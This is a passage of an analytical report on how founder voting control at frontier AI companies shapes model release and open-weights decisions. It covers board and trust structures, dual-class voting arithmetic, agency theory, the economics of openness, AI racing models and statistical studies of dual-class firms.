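# Chief executive control and the release and openness decisions of frontier AI developers

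## Who decides on a release, and who holds the votes

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability available. For each finished model, the company must decide whether to release it, when, to whom and in what form. At several of these companies, one founder or a small group of founders has voting control, meaning enough votes to decide any ordinary shareholder vote alone. Frontier developers also make promises about their models, some to publish them for anyone to use and some to hold back a model that fails a safety test. When the person who made the promise also controls the company, it is unclear who else could enforce it, though directors, trustees, courts and regulators are candidates.

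### From finished model to publication

*Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the publicly known parts of how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, decides whether to release a model. After OpenAI trains a model, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The group works under the company's Preparedness Framework, which is a safety framework. Safety frameworks are a developer's published rules for testing models and for the safeguards a model needs before release. The group only advises, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone designated in his place decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

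OpenAI's commercial company answers to a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which has a Safety and Security Committee. Under an October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, this committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But a release the chief executive has approved goes ahead unless the committee intervenes.

The board of directors can replace the person who decides on releases, which is a blunter power than deciding on a particular model. OpenAI's foundation appoints and removes every director of the commercial company, which also gives it leverage over the chief executive, as Whitehead points out in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*. Anthropic has a comparable body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of its board. According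 to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and has to work through the directors it chooses. It is less clear who at Anthropic has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for such decisions to go to the board.

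Shareholders do not vote on model releases. In an ordinary company, they elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive, who runs the business, including releases. The closest shareholders come to voting on a release is voting on a shareholder proposal. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had four proposals about AI at its annual meeting in June 2026. They concerned water use, the board's oversight of AI, misinformation, and the data used to train Alphabet's models. None asked shareholders to approve or block a release. All four failed, and the most popular received 12.21% support, according to the filing analysis *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026).

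The AI proposals would probably have failed even without the founders' extra votes. The analysis recalculated the results without Alphabet's ten-vote shares, assuming that their holders had all sided with the board, and support for the most popular AI proposal rose to only an estimated 37.6%. The extra votes did defeat a proposal to give every share one vote, which won 31.10% as counted and an estimated 95.9% without the ten-vote shares. Outside investors were nearly unanimous in supporting equal voting rights, but far fewer supported the AI proposals.

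Control over releases therefore depends on who chooses the directors. A controlling shareholder (a person or group with voting control, or with enough power to direct the company in practice) does not have to vote on a model release, because directors know beforehand that they can lose their seats for blocking a launch, and chief executives know that they can lose their jobs for disappointing the shareholder. Where the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive, the person who decides on a release also picks the people who could overrule the decision. SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, is the clearest case. Elon Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and board chair, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company told prospective investors he would have the power to elect all of its directors.

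### What a company can take back

The form of a release determines how much any of these people can do afterwards. A model's weights are the numerical parameters set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In an open-weights release, the developer publishes the weights, so others can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it, including by training away its refusals. With access through a paid interface, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls. Customers send requests and receive answers, and the developer can watch for misuse, close an account, add a safeguard quickly or switch the model off. A restricted release works the same way but admits only chosen customers or testers. The developer can also withhold the model entirely, or use it only inside the company.

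A developer cannot recall published weights, because a copy works as well as the original. Taking down the download page stops new downloads from that page but doesn't remove the copies people already have. A licence may forbid certain uses, and a court may enforce it against an identifiable company, but the developer cannot enforce it against users it cannot identify. If researchers find a dangerous capability after release, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

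A board can order a paid service closed after its release, so a late review still has some value. For open weights, only a review before publication counts, because the company cannot recall them. A mistaken decision to withhold a model can be reversed, since the company can always publish it later, though the delay may lose it customers.

Even a founder who later turns against openness cannot take back a model that has already been published, but a promise to publish future models depends on the founder's continued goodwill.

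### How a tenth of the shares can outvote the rest

Founders usually keep voting control through dual-class stock, a share structure in which some shares carry more votes than others. Take a founder who owns a fraction f of all the company's shares. Suppose that the founder's shares are the only high-vote shares, that each carries k votes, and that every other share carries one. The founder then has kf votes for every 1 − f in other hands, and the founder's voting power is

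kf / (kf + 1 − f).

Suppose a founder owns a fraction f of a company's shares, each with k votes, and every other share has one vote. The founder has a majority of the votes when kf is greater than 1 − f, or f is greater than 1/(k + 1). Ten votes a share is common, and at k = 10 the threshold is 1/11, or just under 9.1% of the shares.

In a company with 100 shares, where the founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, a founder with 10 shares has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%. With only 9 shares, the founder would have 90 votes and the other shareholders 91. The founder with 10 shares has an economic stake of 10%, meaning a 10% share of the company's profits and value. The gap between voting power and economic stake, called the wedge, is almost 43 percentage points in this case.

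The formula can also be used to estimate ownership from voting power. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a notice to its shareholders, the holding entities of founder and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg owned 315.8 million Class B shares on 20 October 2026 and had 56.1% of the votes. At ten votes a share, they had about 3.16 billion of the 5.63 billion votes. If every other Meta share carried a single vote, these entities would own about 11.3% of the company. The true figure is somewhat higher because a few other people also hold ten-vote shares, so the remaining votes represent fewer shares.

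High-vote shares normally turn into ordinary ones when a founder sells them. Under that rule, Zuckerberg's entities could sell about 62 million shares, a fifth of their holding, before their share of the votes fell to half. Dual-class stock thus limits how much a founder can sell while keeping a majority of the votes. Companies loosen that limit by issuing non-voting shares, as Meta moved to do in October 2026. Zuckerberg's entities approved the change by signing a written consent, without a meeting or a vote of the other shareholders.

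Alphabet has had non-voting shares for years, and they push the threshold well below 1/11. If a fraction n of all shares carries no vote, the founder needs only f greater than (1 − n)/(k + 1). Non-voting stock makes up 45% of Alphabet's shares, so about 5% of the company would be enough for a majority. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, the ten-vote class makes up 6.9% of the shares and has 58.9% of the votes. The company pays its staff in non-voting stock, so each year's awards dilute shareholders' economic stakes without diluting their votes.

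A founder can control director elections with less than half of the votes. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, a director needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting. Holders of 91.3% of the votes took part in June 2026, so a block of about 46% would have decided any director's election.

Under the terms in SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, the Class B holders also elect a majority of the board by themselves. Musk can therefore choose most of the directors as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, even if his share of all votes falls below half. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected in a letter to the company that buyers of the ordinary shares would have little or no say in how it is governed.

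A company in this position can claim a stock-exchange status called controlled company, which waives some of the exchange's rules on board independence. A company qualifies if one holder or group can elect most of its directors. SpaceX and Anthropic both have this status. Whitehead notes that it lets SpaceX do without an independent board or compensation committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has used it to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. The waiver matters less than it sounds, because it creates no votes and an independent nominating committee could do little against a holder who can elect the whole board. But without such a committee, no group of directors has a formal duty to propose someone the founder would not have picked.

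### Who holds control in late 2026

The figures for the six companies differ in quality. Those for Meta, Alphabet and Anthropic rest on securities filings of 2026. The reported figures for SpaceX changed during its listing. In April, The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put Musk's holding at about 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity. In May, investingLive (2026) reported from the company's filing that he had 12.3% of the one-vote shares and 93.6% of the ten-vote shares, for 85.1% of the votes. Those percentages imply that he held about half of all SpaceX shares, so the two accounts disagree on his stake as well as his votes. For the period after the listing, JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) gives more than 82% of the votes, from the prospectus of 3 June. Musk has a large majority of the votes in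 all three accounts, so the differences do not affect who controls the company.

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, is private, and outsiders know about its ownership only from registry entries and unnamed sources. Its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, holds no high-vote shares. In spring 2026 he raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%, according to Chinese company registry records cited in DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake*, and a partnership he controls held the rest. When DeepSeek took outside money in June, most investors had to put it into another partnership under his management. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* relays a report that these investors have no votes and that a state AI fund is the only exception, but Reuters could not verify this at the time. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes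 China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* puts Liang's holding before the round at nearly 90%, while ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026) puts his control at about 84%. Griessel's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has since raised another $15 billion, so the June figures may be out of date.

Two bodies share control of Anthropic. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned jointly by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while the trust elects most of the board. Neither body's special share has any claim on profits. The founders' financial stake is in ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the two Amodeis each hold 3.2% of these after the November listing, and that the other five founders hold similar amounts.

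*Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal on the investor platform PRI, puts the economic stake of Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, at less than 11%. This is the best available figure on their ownership, but it comes from their critics.

| Developer | Who holds control | Voting power | Economic stake | Is the controlling holder chief executive? | Date and source |
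|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 56.1% | At least about 11% (arithmetic) | Yes | October 2026, Meta |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | More than 82% after listing | About 42% (April); about 50% on the May figures (arithmetic) | Yes | April to June 2026, The Next Web, investingLive, JBizNews |
| Alphabet | Larry Page (27.4%) and Sergey Brin (25.3%) | 52.7% together | Less than 11% together (undated) | No, Sundar Pichai is | April 2026, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, PRI |
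| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes every director | 26% | No, Sam Altman is | November 2026, Stokel-Walker |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust and the seven co-founders | Trust: four of seven directors. Founders: 50.1% of general votes | Trust: none. Founders: about 3.2% of ordinary shares each | Dario Amodei is one of the seven | November 2026, Stokel-Walker, Financial Express |
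| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | About 84% (reported) | Nearly 90% before the June round | Yes | June 2026, ciw.news, Mint |

The second-to-last column matters most for releases. At Meta, SpaceX and DeepSeek, the same person runs the company and can choose its directors. Zuckerberg's 56% of the votes and Musk's 82% give them much the same power in an ordinary vote. The larger share mainly means that Musk could sell more shares without losing his majority.

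Alphabet is the exception among the founder-controlled companies. Its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists Page and Brin as directors, Pichai as chief executive and an outsider, John Hennessy, as chair. Neither founder alone has a majority of the votes. Pichai has to keep the confidence of people who could remove him if they agreed, so his position is closer to that of an ordinary company's chief executive than to Zuckerberg's.

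OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has no formal control, but many directors sit on both the foundation's board and the company's. Whitehead infers from this overlap that power is shifting to Altman, but she cites no decision in which the foundation gave way. Some of the arrangements suggest the opposite. For example, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board.

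### When governance has bound a founder

The table records who could overrule whom, but not whether anyone has done so. Governance has bound a founder if an arrangement that the founder could not switch off changed a release decision against the founder's wishes. To establish this, there must be a rule or promise that predates the decision, and evidence of what the founder wanted, such as an announced plan, an internal message or testimony. Someone outside the founder's control must have used a power or threatened to, and the founder must not have then replaced the people or rewritten the rule and gone ahead. The same test applies to a chief executive who dominates a company without owning the votes.

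Many apparent checks on a chief executive's control over releases do not constrain it. A founder who withholds a model for fear of lawsuits, or to keep it from competitors, is responding to incentives, which does not show that anyone else could have blocked the release. A safety framework also fails to constrain a company that loosens it shortly before a model would have breached it, even though the company has broken no rule. OpenAI's board did use its power when it dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Although he had no controlling block of votes, an employee revolt and investor pressure brought him back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The dismissal was not about a release either, since an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety.

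The test will miss some real cases, because a founder who expects a committee to refuse may never ask, and that kind of veto leaves no public record. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker how hard it is to judge a company's governance when the law requires it to disclose so little. The lack of recorded vetoes is therefore weak evidence that boards are powerless, and it is no evidence that they are effective. To show that a quiet veto had worked, someone would have to produce the minutes, testify, or identify a launch the founder had planned and the person who stopped it.

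## Economic theory: how voting control changes incentives and promises

A founder with voting control can make release decisions that the other shareholders would reject. Scholars disagree about why founders want that freedom. According to agency theory, it lets them follow their own preferences, largely at other people's expense. A rival account is that it protects a business plan that investors cannot yet judge. Both explanations come from research on companies in general, but they lead to different expectations about a founder who publishes or withholds a model.

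### Two explanations of founder control

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, treat shareholders as principals who hire a manager as their agent to make decisions for them. When both sides pursue their own interests, the manager will sometimes act against the shareholders' interests. Jensen and Meckling call the resulting losses agency costs, which include what the shareholders spend on monitoring the manager, what the manager spends on guaranteeing good behaviour, and the loss that remains despite both.

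A sole owner who spends company money on a pet project pays the full cost, but an owner who has sold half the company pays only half, so the project costs that owner less than it costs the company. Jensen and Meckling conclude that the company will be worth less under such an owner than under a sole owner, however competitive its market is.

In most companies, either the threat of removal or a large ownership stake discourages whoever is in control from making bad decisions. Where ownership is dispersed, shareholders can replace a manager who owns almost no stock. A majority owner can't be replaced but bears most of the cost of a bad decision. Dual-class stock can give a founder both a small stake and a secure position, so that neither limit applies. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000) argue in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* that this threatens to combine the incentive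 problems of both kinds of company, and that the costs rise at an increasing rate as the controller's stake shrinks.

Goshen and Hamdani (2016), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, doubt that most controlling shareholders aim to exploit the others. In their account, a founder has an "idiosyncratic vision", a strategy he or she sincerely expects to beat the market but cannot prove to outsiders. Explaining it fully might reveal it to competitors, or investors might know the same facts and still disagree. Business plans also take years, and control prevents investors who lose confidence after a setback from stopping one halfway. If the plan works, all shareholders gain in proportion to their shares.

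Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first company and wanted to build and sell cars immediately, while Ford wanted to perfect the design. The investors eventually shut the company down. Those in his second company also pressed him to start production, and they replaced him when he resisted. He kept control of the third, the Ford Motor Company. Goshen and Hamdani do not claim that founders are always right. Ford's second company, renamed Cadillac, succeeded without him, with the car he had designed.

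The two accounts can be hard to tell apart from outside. A founder who publishes a valuable model against investors' advice may expect openness to make the company worth more. That is a vision, and everyone shares the gain if it proves right. But the founder may instead want the admiration of programmers or influence in Washington, which are private benefits even though no money changes hands. Goshen and Hamdani include pride, fame and political power in this category. Many founders probably have both motives, and they have good reason to talk only about the vision.

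The size of a founder's stake helps show whether Goshen and Hamdani's argument applies. Their argument centers on controllers who hold a majority of the equity as well as the votes, and who therefore bear most of the losses from their own mistakes. Musk comes close to that description with between 42% and 50% of SpaceX, but Zuckerberg does not, since he owns only a little over a tenth of Meta.

### The wedge in numbers

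A small model shows how much the stake matters. A controlling founder owns a fraction a of a company and is considering a policy that would change the company's value by V. The policy also brings the founder a benefit b that no other shareholder receives, valued at the most the founder would personally pay for it. If nobody can remove the founder, the founder adopts the policy when

aV + b > 0.

If the founder's stake (a) is 13% and the benefit (b) is worth $1 billion (both figures are illustrative), the founder accepts any company loss of up to b/a, or about $7.7 billion. At that limit, the founder's shares lose $1 billion, which the benefit offsets. The other shareholders lose $6.7 billion and get nothing in return.

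| Founder's economic stake | Largest company loss the founder accepts for a $1 billion benefit | Part of the loss that falls on other shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.0 billion | None |
| 50% | $2.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 25% | $4.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 13% | $7.7 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 5% | $20.0 billion | $19.0 billion |

Bebchuk and colleagues reach the same result through a choice between two projects. In their example, the worse project brings the controller an extra benefit equal to 3% of that project's value. A controller with half of the equity will choose the worse project only if the better one is worth less than 3% more. For a controller with a tenth of the equity, that limit rises to 27%. They count the controller's benefit as part of a project's value, so their limit is b(1 − a)/a, which gives the figures in the table's last column.

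The formula applies whatever the founder wants. A founder who believes in open models might publish one that the company could have sold. Another, afraid of what a model could do, might withhold it even as customers leave. A third might launch too early to beat a rival and let the company pay for the failures. If each owns 13% of the company and values the outcome at $1 billion, each will accept the same $7.7 billion loss to the company. A large wedge lets a founder move far from the most profitable policy, but it does not predict the direction.

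The formula also shows why votes matter as well as stakes. For a hired chief executive with 0.1% of the shares, it gives an absurd limit of $1 trillion, since the board would dismiss the executive long before that point. For the formula to describe a hired executive, the expected cost of dismissal must be subtracted from the left-hand side. Voting control reduces that cost to nearly zero.

A holder with no economic stake adopts any policy with a positive b, whatever it does to the company's value. The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board are roughly in this position by design. Separating power from profit worries investors in Meta, but it makes a trustee useful to someone who wants safety to outweigh revenue. It also means that the trustees' judgement has to restrain their choices, as a financial stake does elsewhere.

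Nobody can observe b directly. It may be very large for a founder with tens of billions of dollars, who can afford to give up a billion for a cause or a place in history. Bebchuk and colleagues expect legal protection for minority shareholders to limit private benefits. But their examples are self-dealing and taking business opportunities, whereas a founder who publishes a model out of conviction has taken nothing that a court could order returned.

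### When publishing weights pays

Publishing a model can be the most profitable choice, even for a company with no controlling founder. Developers who learn to work with it may later buy hosting or other services from the company. According to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), openness can also help a company steer technical standards towards its own infrastructure. Publication may attract researchers who want others to use their work, and it may win political goodwill. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act already rewards openness by exempting open-source models from certain disclosure and documentation duties, unless the developer makes money from them.

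But once a developer publishes a model, customers can run it themselves or rent it from a cheaper host, and stop paying the developer. People harmed by misuse may sue. Rivals can study the model and build on it, though how much they learn depends on what else the developer publishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most so-called open-source models are only open-weight, because the developer keeps the training code and data, and that Meta attached restrictive licence conditions to its Llama models.

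Openness can also benefit a company by making a complement to its main product cheaper, and this gain explains much of the difference between companies. Two products are complements if people use them together, so that a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. A company that earns its money from one therefore has a reason to make the other as cheap as possible, which technology companies call commoditising the complement. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds a precedent in software, where closed-source companies profited from open source because cheaper inputs expanded the use of a service and whoever owned the bottleneck kept charging for access. The paper regards open-weight releases by American laboratories as the same strategy. It also warns that the strategy hurt firms whose main product became the commodity.

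An advertising company can already use its own model at cost without publishing it, so publishing it raises advertising profit only if other people's use of the model does. That could happen if outsiders improve the model or use it to make more content and advertisements for the company's platforms, or if its availability stops a rival from becoming the only supplier.

These gains and costs fit into a second formula. Let Q be the profit the company will earn, over the model's commercial life, from its other businesses that benefit from cheap AI, and g the proportion by which publication raises it. Let S be the profit from selling access to the model, and d the fraction of it that publication destroys. A stands for the remaining gains (adoption, recruitment and political standing) and K for the remaining costs (help to rivals, liability and whatever misuse costs the company itself). Publication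 raises the company's value if

gQ + A > dS + K.

The next table applies this to two invented companies, using illustrative amounts. Both companies assume that publication would raise their other profits by 1% and cut their access profits by 40%.

| | Advertising company | Seller of model access |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from other businesses (Q) | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Gain in those businesses (gQ) | $1.0 billion | $0.1 billion |
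| Other gains (A) | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Profit from selling access (S) | $0.5 billion | $20 billion |
| Access profit lost (dS) | $0.2 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Other costs (K) | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Change in company value | +$0.5 billion | −$8.2 billion |

Once the advertising company's expected profit from selling access passes $1.75 billion, publication lowers the company's value, even though advertising still earns more than fifty times as much. A founder who owns 13% and values openness at $1 billion would continue publishing until access profits reached about $21 billion. Between those two thresholds, the company publishes only if the founder controls the decision. Below $1.75 billion, a hired manager would publish too, so an open release is not evidence of a founder's idealism.

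Other changes can also reverse the effect. If a competitor has already published an equally good model, AI is already cheap and the company gains little by making it cheaper, though it also has fewer fees left to lose. The better a model is than its rivals, the more the company gives away by publishing it.

Estimates of d conflict. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* argues that few customers can turn published weights into a working service, because doing so requires specialised chips, machine-learning staff, and in-house testing and monitoring. But customers can pay someone else to host the model. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites two studies which found that open-weight models cost 70–90% less to use than closed models of equal ability. That discount gives even customers without engineers a reason to leave.

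The industry's history broadly fits the formula. Björkegren recounts how OpenAI encouraged publication at its founding in 2015, released its first language model openly, published the second in stages, and withheld the weights of GPT-3 and most later models. The company cited the risk of misuse, while observers noted that the change came as models were becoming commercially useful. Safety and profit were both reasons to withhold the weights, so the decision does not show which one motivated it.

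A profit-seeking developer may also change how open it is more than once. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study a developer that sets its fee and its degree of openness together. A customer adapts the model for an application, and a competing developer appears in a second period. Openness makes adaptation cheaper, but some of what the developer publishes also makes it easier to switch to the competitor. The customer also gains experience that is useful only with the original model.

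If that experience counts for little, the developer cannot keep the customer, so it opens fully and charges a high fee while it can. If experience counts for more, the developer restricts openness to stop the customer from leaving. If it counts for a great deal, the developer cuts its fee and partly reopens. Openness therefore falls and then rises as lock-in strengthens, even if no one's beliefs change. Xu and colleagues leave out safety and founders' preferences, so their result is a useful baseline. A company that closes its models and later reopens some of them may only be responding to its market.

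They also find that forcing a developer to be fully open can lower total welfare, even though the competitor gains a customer. A developer that can no longer keep its customer loses its reason to charge a low fee, and the higher fee can discourage more use than the openness encourages. Welfare falls if this early loss exceeds the later gain from making the competitor's model easier to adapt. So the public might gain less than a founder's promise of complete openness suggests, even if someone could enforce it.

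None of these calculations counts all the harm from misuse, because a company includes only the part it expects to pay for. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models that harm as a contest between attackers and defenders whose AI capabilities depend on a laboratory's release policy. Defenders benefit from being ahead of attackers, but not from an equal increase in both sides' capabilities. Early access gives defenders a lead that an immediate public release would forgo. The paper's capability estimates come from a panel of language models, so its mechanism is more persuasive than its numbers. If the mechanism is right, open publication causes harm that a restricted release avoids, mostly to people outside the company.

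### Promises that the founder can revise

A promise to publish future models, or to hold back dangerous ones, is credible only if the founder would lose more than they would gain by breaking it. A promise can be worth making today but not worth keeping later. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and its classic treatment is Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's 1977 work on government policy.

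For example, developers build on a company's early open models partly because they expect more to follow. By the time a later model is good enough to sell, those developers have already invested their effort, and the company has gained much of the benefit of its promise. The fees it would give up by releasing the model openly are also at their highest. For the advertising company in the table, the promise costs nothing until access profits pass $1.75 billion and then costs more as those profits grow, so it is hardest to keep for the most profitable models.

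In an ordinary company, the board may fire a chief executive who breaks a promise. A controlling founder elects the board, which can usually rewrite a policy that has become inconvenient. Customers, developers and employees can still leave, however many votes the founder holds. But the wedge between the founder's voting power and economic stake weakens this penalty too. If a broken promise costs the company $5 billion in lost business, a founder with a 13% stake loses only $650 million.

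The founder also receives only 13% of whatever the company gains by breaking its promise, which reduces the temptation to break it. A founder who made the promise out of conviction may therefore keep it longer than a hired manager would. But everyone else then has to rely on the founder's convictions, which can change without notice.

Concern for reputation may lead controllers to keep their promises. Bebchuk and colleagues observe that when controllers with a bad reputation need to sell more shares, investors offer less for them. Frontier developers raise money often, so they face this pressure, but it protects promises made to investors. An investor who wants higher profits may be glad when a company stops giving its models away or cuts short a safety delay.

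A founder can make a promise more believable to outsiders by giving up some power. Jensen and Meckling include such guarantees among the costs an agent may choose to bear. Bebchuk and colleagues suggest that a controller could borrow money for this purpose, since lenders write detailed restrictions into their contracts and can demand early repayment if the company breaches them. A promise about releasing models would need something similar, such as a contract that an outsider can enforce or a veto that the founder cannot withdraw. Such a commitment would limit the freedom from interference that Goshen and Hamdani think founders value most.

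Promises of openness and of caution fail in different ways because published weights cannot be recalled. A founder who has published one model can break a promise of openness only by withholding later models, whereas a founder who withholds a model has to keep withholding it. If the company had a 5% chance of giving in each quarter, it would have only a 54% chance of holding out for three years. A new chief executive, a cash shortage or a rival's launch could end the policy abruptly. If the company then published the weights, it could not reverse the decision, while a company that breaks a promise of openness can still make amends by publishing late.

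### Racing, and whether control makes caution affordable

Rivals can make a promise of caution hard to keep, even for a founder who means it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

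When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth se. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n among n teams. The gain and the cost balance at

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that expression is above 1. With μ = 1 and the greatest enmity (e = 1), two teams each choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the danger with two teams and reduces it to 60% with five. Information can make things worse. If two teams at full enmity know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival has to cut corners to stay in front.

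Founder control affects the model through enmity, e. An investor who owns shares in several developers loses little when one overtakes another. A founder has a fortune and a reputation tied to a single company, and may also believe that a particular rival would use the technology badly. If such a founder controls the company, its decisions reflect the founder's enmity, which may be much higher than the average shareholder's.

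Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies similar reasoning to the speed of research. Each laboratory gets the full benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the risk its speed creates. In the main calculation, three racing laboratories pass through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interest would stretch this to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from another group's scenario, so the results illustrate the size of the incentive and are not forecasts. A voluntary pledge to keep to the slower pace would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again.

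Gan also finds that complete openness would end the race. If every laboratory immediately published its findings on capabilities, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk of its own research. Open-weights releases are much less open than this, since they usually come after a delay and without the training methods. Gan notes that delays and private research both restore the incentive to race.

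A defender of founder control can reply that it lets a chief executive be cautious. Investors who want revenue this year may punish a chief executive who delays a model, but they cannot remove a controlling founder. Ford's first investors closed his company because he would not start selling before he thought the car was ready. A founder who owns 13% of a company and values a safer release at $1 billion can accept a delay that costs the company $5 billion, because the founder's share of the loss is only $650 million. A hired chief executive with the same convictions might lose the job over such a delay. Goshen and Hamdani add that stock markets may favour short-term results, though they acknowledge that this claim is controversial.

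The reply is correct but incomplete. Outside investors have not pushed strongly for caution either. Alphabet's AI proposals in 2026 would probably have failed even if every share had carried one vote. But control protects a reckless founder just as well as a careful one. It also does not restrain competitors, and in Gan's calculations one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. If one of three equal laboratories slows slightly, the other two slow as well only if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each company would keep without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

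## Statistical studies of founder-controlled companies

Economic theory gives reasons to expect founder control to both help and harm a company's other shareholders. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have compared American dual-class companies with companies where every share has one vote. Their samples cover hundreds of companies, from newspapers to software makers, but their results concern share prices, pay, acquisitions and returns rather than release decisions. The evidence specific to AI is much more limited, consisting of shareholder votes and a few scorecards of developers' safety practices.

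### Votes, stakes and company value

The effects of share structures are hard to measure because founders choose the structure. A founder whom investors are eager to back can insist on extra votes, and may also run an unusually good company that would be worth more than others even if the extra votes did it no good. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, review a study by Aggarwal and colleagues which found that founders kept control more often when private capital was plentiful in their industry, which strengthened their bargaining position. The bias could also make extra votes look worse than they are, if the founders who ask for them are the ones who expect to quarrel with their shareholders.

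Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, compiled the first comprehensive list of American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity. The study measures company value by Tobin's q, roughly market value divided by the value of assets. In simple comparisons, q was higher where insiders owned more of the equity and lower where they held more of the votes, both of which fit agency theory.

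Gompers and colleagues used instruments to separate the effect of the share structure from the effect of the founder. An instrument is a feature that makes a dual-class structure more likely but does not otherwise affect the company's value. One was whether the company bore a person's name. Adams and Ferreira doubt that this qualifies, because such a name usually means that a founder or family is involved, and founders can affect value directly. The instruments also predicted share structure only weakly. When Gompers and colleagues applied them, the harmful effect of insiders' votes on value almost disappeared, while the benefit of insiders' equity mostly remained. The study is therefore better evidence that value falls when insiders own little equity than that it falls when they hold extra votes.

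*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) examined how insiders use their control. Its largest sample has 503 dual-class companies, where insiders held on average 67% of the votes and 39% of the equity. Where insiders had more votes relative to their equity, a dollar of company cash was worth less to outside shareholders, chief executives earned more, and capital spending added less to the company's value. Share prices also reacted worse to acquisitions, and companies were less likely to abandon a deal that the market disliked. This last result is the most relevant to release decisions, because it concerns whether a controlled company drops a plan its investors oppose.

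Masulis and colleagues did not use instrumental variables, arguing that no credible ones existed and that weak ones could make the estimates worse. They compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones, and the patterns held, but matching cannot remove differences that are not in the data. Their ratio also rises both when insiders gain votes and when they sell equity, so the results do not show which of the two causes the harm.

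The companies in both samples were very different from today's AI developers. The typical dual-class company of the 1990s was a family business, often in the media. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, founder-controlled dual-class companies made up 3% of new listings between 1994 and 2006 and 19% between 2017 and 2019.

### A premium that fades with age

Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), in *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, matched 563 dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 with single-class companies in the same industry that had similar assets and profits and had listed within two years of them. At the end of the year of listing, the dual-class companies had an average Tobin's q of 3.20, against 2.81 for the single-class companies, a premium of about 14%. With further controls, the premium lasted through the sixth year. From the seventh year, the dual-class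 companies traded at a discount of about 0.2 in q.

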